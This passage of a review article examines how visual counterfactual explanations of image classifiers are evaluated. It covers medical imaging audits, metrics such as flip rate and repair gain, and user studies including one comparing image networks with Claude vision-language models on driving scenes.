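The average of the plain and robust classifiers kept nearly all of the plain classifier's accuracy and gave explanations as good as the robust classifier's. This is surprising because the average has low accuracy under attack, but the arithmetic explains it. Suppose invisible noise raises the plain classifier's confidence in "healthy" to 1.0, while the robust classifier's stays at 0.1. The average is 0.55, which is enough to change the decision, so the attack succeeds. A budget search continues past this point,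 and it can raise the average further only by raising the robust classifier's confidence, which takes visible changes. A search for the smallest change would probably have stopped at the noise.

The counterfactuals did not locate the damage better than the two older methods. All the overlaps are low. If a map and the outlines cover equal areas, an overlap of 0.13 means that only about 23% of each lies within the other. The paper calls the three methods equally good, but says counterfactuals have the advantage of showing how an eye would change as the disease progresses or recedes. With all three methods, it was still hard to explain why a healthy eye is healthy, because there is no damage to point to.

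The study found no spurious feature. In one photograph, the search did not change an artefact near the optic nerve, and the paper presents this as a sign that the classifier correctly ignores it. One picture is weak evidence, since a search may leave a feature unchanged because other changes raise the confidence faster.

In a follow-up study, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) made counterfactuals by combining a plain and a robust classifier with a diffusion model. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw two real photographs and one counterfactual at a time and had to pick out the counterfactual. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With counterfactuals made without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time.

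In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or diseased. Their answers matched the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals. The test was too small to rule out a larger difference, and Ilanchezian and colleagues used only counterfactuals that most participants in the first test had mistaken for real photographs.

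These results suggest that the images could help teach students or patients what the disease looks like. They are less useful for finding faults in the classifier. When the goal was a healthy eye, the diffusion model removed damage even when guided only by the plain classifier, whose gradient produced hardly any visible damage when the goal was a diseased eye. Some of the apparent knowledge of healthy eyes may therefore come from the diffusion model rather than the classifier. Picking only the most convincing images also hinders an audit, because auditors need to see the odd ones too.

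### Dermatologists as auditors

It takes training to judge whether a change to a mole is medically meaningful. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make counterfactuals for classifiers of skin images and had physicians describe what had changed. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), concerns distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it.

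The dermatologists found that the classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment in the spot, as doctors do. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a clinic with different equipment might get different diagnoses for the same patients.

A developer can confirm the effect of colour balance much as they would the watermark's, by shifting the colours of ordinary photographs and running the classifier again. Skin texture is harder to test because it can be related to age and sun damage, which affect the risk of melanoma. A classifier that relies on texture may be using real medical information, and only a doctor can judge whether it should.

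### How many suspicions are wrong?

Boreiko and colleagues describe three faults in a classifier with 1,000 classes, but they don't report how many classes they examined or how many suspected faults turned out not to be real. They found the faults by looking at pictures, which makes absurd-looking faults easier to find. People notice lettering on an apple, but they would probably accept a slightly wrong shade of green as part of the apple. The published cases therefore show that visual counterfactuals can expose faults, but not how often a suspicious picture points to a real fault.

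Planted faults provide part of the answer, because the researcher knows what the search should find. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, using training data in which the person's sex predicted the label in 98% of the pictures. Experiments of this kind measure how often a method finds a fault that exists. Measuring false alarms would also require a classifier trained on balanced data, where sex does not predict hair colour, and people who examine both classifiers' counterfactuals without knowing which is which. A false alarm would be any case in which they concluded that the balanced classifier relied on sex, but a direct test like the one with the watermark found no such effect.

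## How can one tell whether a counterfactual is a good explanation?

According to Bender and colleagues, earlier evaluations of visual counterfactuals mostly measured how small the change was and how natural the image looked. An image can do well on both and still be unfaithful, meaning it does not show what the classifier uses. It can also be faithful but useless if it does not help anyone understand the classifier better.

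For example, the photograph of bell peppers covered in lettering was valid and faithful but not realistic. It became useful only because somebody noticed the letters and looked through the training photographs.

### Scores for the image

Researchers usually measure validity by the flip rate, the share of attempts in which the classifier changes its decision. For closeness, they report pixel distances and LPIPS, and sometimes check whether the image's content is preserved. With portraits, they can use a face recognition network to test whether both pictures show the same person, or count how many attributes, such as hair colour or glasses, have changed.

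*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) compared several methods on photographs taken from cars, which a classifier sorts into "stop" and "move". ACE, which filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, had a flip rate of 99.9% with its l_1 penalty. Its FID was 1.02, and the changed photographs had a similarity of 0.997 to the originals (the maximum is 1). These scores are almost perfect because the photographs hardly changed. The slides for *V-CECE* call scattered pixel edits "good for metrics, bad for humans", and Spanos and colleagues object that people may struggle to see why the class changed.

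Augustin and colleagues designed a cross-over evaluation for DVCE that makes it harder for a method to score well by leaving images unchanged. It puts the original and target classes in separate sets and uses FID to compare the results only with real photographs from the target set. If cougars are in the original set and cheetahs are in the target set, a cougar that stays a cougar makes the score worse.

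FID still compares whole groups of images. If a method drew lynxes for cheetah targets and equally many cheetahs for lynx targets, its FID would be the same as if it had drawn both correctly. The classifier's confidence would normally reveal the mix-up, but not if the classifier also confuses the two animals.

Together, these scores exclude the crudest failures, but none of them measures faithfulness. Measuring faithfulness requires knowing in advance which image features the classifier uses.

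### Tests with a known answer

Goyal and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on their method of swapping regions between photographs. Each picture was a grid of nine cells, with a circle, a square or a triangle in one cell and nothing in the others. Their network classified these pictures perfectly. To turn "circle" into "square", the method had to replace the cell containing the circle with the cell containing the square from another picture, and it found the right pair every time. The test was easy, though, because the classifier had nothing but the shape to use.

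Bender and colleagues made the test harder by training classifiers on data with a shortcut, a spurious feature that predicts the class during training. In one collection of portraits, a mark like a copyright tag in the bottom right corner predicted whether the person was smiling. A second collection, called Square, contained artificial images of a square on a plain background. The square's brightness was supposed to determine the class, but the background's brightness correlated with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. In the third, Camelyon17, the task was to recognise cancer in tissue samples, but all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

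They started from a list of requirements that Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for explaining expert systems, an older kind of AI program, rather than from the scores already in use. They adopted three of these requirements: fidelity, understandability and sufficiency.

Fidelity has two measures. To see whether a flip depends on a quirk of one set of weights, Bender and colleagues train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the flips also occur in this copy. They also check whether the counterfactuals change the dominant feature, such as the background in Square, as often as they should:

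dominant rate = how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature / how often that feature really dominates

For understandability, they describe each image by a short list of meaningful features, such as 40 attributes of a face, and measure how far the change is concentrated in one of them:

sparsity = 1 − (average change in the other features) / (largest change in any feature)

Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough information to act on. They measure it by making two counterfactuals for the same image and comparing the directions of their changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂:

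diversity = 1 − cosine of the angle between Δ₁ and Δ₂

If each pixel counts as a feature, the four-pixel classifier shows how improving one measure can worsen another. The smallest l_2 change that flips the decision, (0.33, 0.17, 0, −0.33), has a sparsity of 0.5. The smallest l_1 change, (0.375, 0, 0, −0.375), raises the sparsity to 0.67 but is less close to the original image, with an l_2 length of 0.53 instead of 0.50. Changing a single pixel would give a perfect sparsity of 1 but would not be valid, because it can raise the classifier's score by at most 1 and the flip requires 1.5.

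Making counterfactuals more diverse can also require larger changes. Brightening the first two pixels by 0.5 each is just enough to bring the score to 0, and so is brightening the second pixel and darkening the fourth by 0.5 each. This pair has a diversity of 0.5, but each change has a length of 0.71, well above the minimum.

### Flipping the decision and repairing the classifier

Bender and colleagues' own method, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), has at least one mechanism for each requirement. It first trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, so that small local irregularities are less likely to misdirect the search. A diffusion model keeps the image looking natural. After every step, the method restores the original pixels in parts of the image that should not change, whereas ACE does this only at the end. The search stops when the original classifier's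 prediction changes.

A lock then forces the next counterfactual to differ. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removed the bow tie, the second must keep it and might remove the hat instead. For one smiling portrait, SCE produced one counterfactual that covered the smile with heavy make-up and another that left the smile unchanged but drew a dark outline around the face.

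The most informative measure in the study is the gain from repairing the classifier. A simulated user, a program that knows the correct features, receives the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. Bender and colleagues retrain the classifier and test it on images without the planted correlation:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before

If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the gain is 50%, because half the errors are gone. The table compares SCE with ACE and with DiME and FastDiME, two other methods that use diffusion models. All the classifiers are small networks of the same design, and all numbers are percentages.

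| Method | Copyright tag: flip rate | Gain | Square: flip rate | Gain | Tissue: flip rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 37.8 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 3.0 | 31.9 | 9.3 | 93.0 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 8.3 | 24.0 | −3.3 | 77.5 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 53.0 | 22.0 |

On the tissue samples, DiME had the highest flip rate, yet the classifier was slightly worse after the repair. SCE had the lowest flip rate and the largest gain. DiME's counterfactuals almost never changed the dominant feature (its dominant rate was 2.1%), which helps to explain its failure. The imitating network also confirmed fewer than half of DiME's flips. Ranking the four methods by flip rate alone would have put them in nearly the reverse order of their gains.

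Averages over successful images can be just as misleading. On Square, ACE had a sparsity of 99.5% and the second network confirmed all its flips, but ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images it tried. The other scores are calculated only on successful images, so a method that succeeds only on the easiest images can still score very well.

Bender and colleagues also removed SCE's mechanisms one at a time on Square. Without smoothing, the flip rate fell to 2% and the gain fell from 93.4% to 0. Without the diffusion model, the gain fell to 32.8%. Removing the lock reduced diversity from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only to 89.9%. Square has one dominant shortcut, so a second explanation adds little. Diversity should matter more for a classifier with several faults.

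These results are somewhat biased toward SCE. SCE follows the gradient of a network trained to imitate the classifier, and the fidelity test uses another imitation of the same classifier, so changes that work on one are likely to work on the other. The test also presupposes an answer to the dispute about adversarial noise, because it counts noise that changes only the original classifier's output as unfaithful.

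The gain doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the simulated user. Bender and colleagues present it as a reproducible substitute for a study with people that also avoids ranking explanations by what viewers expect to see. However, their program has perfect information about the features, whereas a person might overlook a slightly darker background, or see it and not realise that it matters.

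### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Some experiments test whether counterfactuals help people learn the classifier's task. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 machine learning graduate students to distinguish pairs of bird species. In each session, a student assigned each of nine training photographs to one of two species, with an example of each species for comparison. After a wrong answer, one group saw the regions that the method would exchange between the two birds, a second saw a Grad-CAM heat map, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. The students then classified five new photographs from memory.

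The students' average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% without an explanation. They averaged 6.2 sessions each, or about 800 test answers across the three groups. Goyal and colleagues report that the confidence level for the improvement with counterfactuals was 87% over no explanation and only 51% over Grad-CAM, both below the usual standard of 95%. They conclude that comparing counterfactuals with attributions needs further study. In a smaller experiment, nine people without knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without an explanation.

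*SCOUT* (2020) nevertheless describes the experiment as showing that counterfactual feedback is "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right. It also criticizes the set-up because Goyal and colleagues drew boxes on complete photographs, so students could learn from parts of the bird outside the boxes. *SCOUT* darkens everything outside the highlighted regions, which makes it easier to attribute any improvement to the explanation.

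The regions also often don't correspond. In Goyal and colleagues' explanations, they showed the same body part only 20% of the time. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) favours exchanges between matching parts and reports that people learned better from them in its own teaching experiment. In one version of the experiment, however, the researchers chose the pairs of photographs on which their method had most improved the matching, so that comparison shows the benefit under favourable conditions.

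None of these experiments shows that people understood the classifier. Suppose a classifier tells two seabirds apart by the water behind them. A faithful counterfactual would change the water, and a learner who relied on the water would fail with birds photographed on land. A method that always exchanged beaks would be better for teaching people to tell the birds apart, but it would hide how the classifier works. Requiring matching body parts could also hide this if the classifier responds to one bird's head and the other's legs.

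### Predicting what the classifier will answer

Researchers can test whether people have learned how a classifier behaves by asking them to predict its outputs. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) did this with a network that labels chest X-rays as healthy or as showing pneumonia. They analysed the answers of 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care.

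Each participant saw either counterfactuals, heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, or heat maps from LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision and marks the most important patches. A slider blended the X-ray into the counterfactual or the heat map. Mertes and colleagues made the counterfactuals with a GAN that they had trained with an extra penalty whenever its output did not change the classifier's answer. The penalty raised the share of outputs that changed the answer from 38% to 95%.

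Participants viewed 12 X-rays, half of which the network had misclassified. For each one, they gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the network's. The researchers asked for both to help participants separate their own judgment from their prediction, because earlier trials had shown that people tend to assume the network reasons as they do. After each prediction, participants learned the network's diagnosis.

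Participants given counterfactuals predicted much better than those given relevance propagation (by 1.47 standard deviations) or LIME (by 1.55). Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Participants given counterfactuals were also more satisfied with the explanations, by 0.70 and 0.64 standard deviations respectively.

The prediction result is weaker evidence of understanding than its size suggests, because participants could still see the explanation during the task. If moving the slider makes cloudy lungs clearer, the counterfactual leads toward "healthy", so the network must have answered "pneumonia". A participant can apply this rule without knowing how the network reaches its answers. Participants could not apply it to the heat maps, which marked only evidence for the predicted class. A fairer test would remove the explanations and ask participants to predict the network's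 answers on new X-rays.

After the task, Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the network used to classify the images. Two annotators gave points for mentioning cloudiness as a sign of pneumonia and clarity as a sign of health. Participants who saw counterfactuals again scored higher, by 0.85 standard deviations over those who saw relevance propagation and 0.66 over those who saw LIME. Some of the others thought the network used the spine, the abdomen or the armpits. These descriptions are better evidence because they show what people had learned from the whole series.

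Even so, cloudiness is also what a doctor would look for. When a classifier relies on the right feature, participants give the same description whether they have learned about pneumonia or about the classifier. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether counterfactuals would have helped people notice if the network had relied on a different feature.

Participants who saw LIME's heat maps predicted the network's decisions far worse than those who saw counterfactuals, but the difference in their trust in the network was not statistically significant. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may have been unjustified.

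A doctor who uses a classifier needs to know when it is wrong. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions from 1 to 5, once with attribution maps and once with counterfactuals. Each counterfactual was an animation of the X-ray changing, with a heat map of the changes. It raised the radiologists' confidence when the classifier had correctly reported a finding, but had no significant effect when the reported finding was false. To help them catch these errors, it would have had to lower their confidence. The study included only two radiologists, so it can't show how others would respond.

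### Are counterfactuals better than plain examples?

Heat maps are a weak baseline if people gain little from them either. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactuals with a baseline that gave users no explanations, only many images alongside the classifier's predictions.

One user study used two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that participants would have no prior knowledge of the classes, as some might of pneumonia. Each animal is built from eight blocks, and the two differ in whether one pair of legs points inward or outward. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also partly predicted the class, but their posture and the background did not.

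A classifier may ignore a planted shortcut, so Sixt and colleagues measured which attributes theirs used. They changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped. Moving the legs flipped it in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1%, and changing the block shape in 3.9%. Changing the background flipped it in 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

In the main experiment, each participant saw one kind of explanation and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw plain examples, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured one animal. A second group saw counterfactuals from an invertible network, in which the classifier's own features can be turned back into a picture, so no separate generator could add anything. A third group saw "concepts", regions that the network represents in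 similar ways. Of 240 people, 192 gave usable answers. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

| Attribute | Plain examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Sixt and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that counterfactuals would do better than plain examples, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The concepts actively misled people, who scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

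Counterfactuals did help with colour, the shortcut that was hardest to find in the grid. Many participants reasoned that colour could not matter because both animals appeared in both colours, but a feature can make one class more likely without always occurring with it. Counterfactuals let them see the colour change along with the classifier's output. Sixt and colleagues corrected the comparisons of single attributes for multiple testing but had not preregistered them, so these findings are less firm than the overall result.

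The opposite problem occurred with the background, which changed slightly in the counterfactuals, by 0.045 on a scale where the legs moved by 0.662. Of the 21 participants who mentioned seeing this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and nine that the change was too small to matter. The 12 participants' mistake is understandable, since changing the background did occasionally flip the classifier's decision. A method can therefore correctly show that a classifier is slightly sensitive to an attribute and still lead people to overestimate that sensitivity. Printing the size of each change beside the picture might help, but only where somebody has defined the attributes.

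This is the best of these experiments for judging whether counterfactuals reveal how a classifier works, because it measures the correct answer and compares counterfactuals with a sensible alternative, a grid of plain examples. Its limits are that the animals are artificial, the classifier had just two classes, and the grid contained enough examples to make the main patterns visible. Plain examples might do worse with a rare feature such as a watermark, which could be missing from all 50 pictures.

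Asking viewers which images they prefer is easier than testing what they have learned about the classifier, and newer papers still ask for preferences. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) presents a method that changes images one object or part at a time, and reports that participants in a user study preferred its more meaningful and subtle edits. Like the ratings by 18 and 20 researchers in earlier studies, these preferences help in choosing between images but do not measure learning.

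### When people and classifiers change their minds

Spanos and colleagues directly compare people with classifiers using changes that both can respond to. Their method, V-CECE, makes one meaningful edit at a time, such as removing a car, and checks the classifier's prediction after each edit.

V-CECE finds the edits for a "stop" photograph by comparing it with the "move" photograph that has the most similar objects. It lists the objects to add, remove or replace, and scores each edit by how far apart the words are in WordNet. An exact algorithm for matching two lists then finds the set of edits with the smallest total distance. A diffusion model makes these edits one by one until the classifier's output changes or no edits remain. The order comes from a vision-language model, from how important each edit is across all the photographs, or from a combination of both.

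Thirty-one participants marked the step in the resulting sequences at which the answer should change from "stop" to "move". They also judged whether the final image had obvious visual errors. The first four classifiers in the table are ordinary image networks, and the others are versions of Claude, a vision-language model that received the question as text.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed | Edits until people changed | Images without obvious errors |
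|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

In one photograph, a car blocked the road. The first edit removed it, and people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both changed their answer to "move". DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits. By then, the pavement and a building had disappeared and a strange halo had appeared. Showing only the final image would have suggested that the building mattered to the decision, but DenseNet might have been reacting to the halo or to the accumulated damage to the image.

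Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models use concepts much as people do and that the ordinary networks do not. The gap of three edits for DenseNet is good evidence of a mismatch, since a classifier for driving scenes ought to respond when the obstacle disappears. But several features of the experiment widen the difference between the two kinds of classifier. The prompt told the Claude models to decide whether the car has to stop, given its surroundings, and to attend to the meaning of the scene, while the ordinary networks had only their training labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose where to place new objects and, in some runs, the order of the edits, so it was partly evaluating edits it had helped plan.

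The sequences also ended as soon as the classifier changed its answer. Participants could say that the scene still required the car to stop, but there was no later step for them to mark. The comparison can therefore measure how much later than people a classifier changes its answer, but not how much earlier. A classifier that switched to "move" when a tree disappeared, while another car still blocked the road, would be more dangerous than one that needed six edits to switch.

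Spanos and colleagues describe their participant group as modest and their results as early insights. They did not measure how much participants disagreed, which matters because one driver may reasonably hesitate where another would move. The Claude models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact numbers are of little use for judging newer ones. V-CECE did, however, reveal a specific fault in Claude 3 Haiku, which associated roadside vegetation with having to stop.
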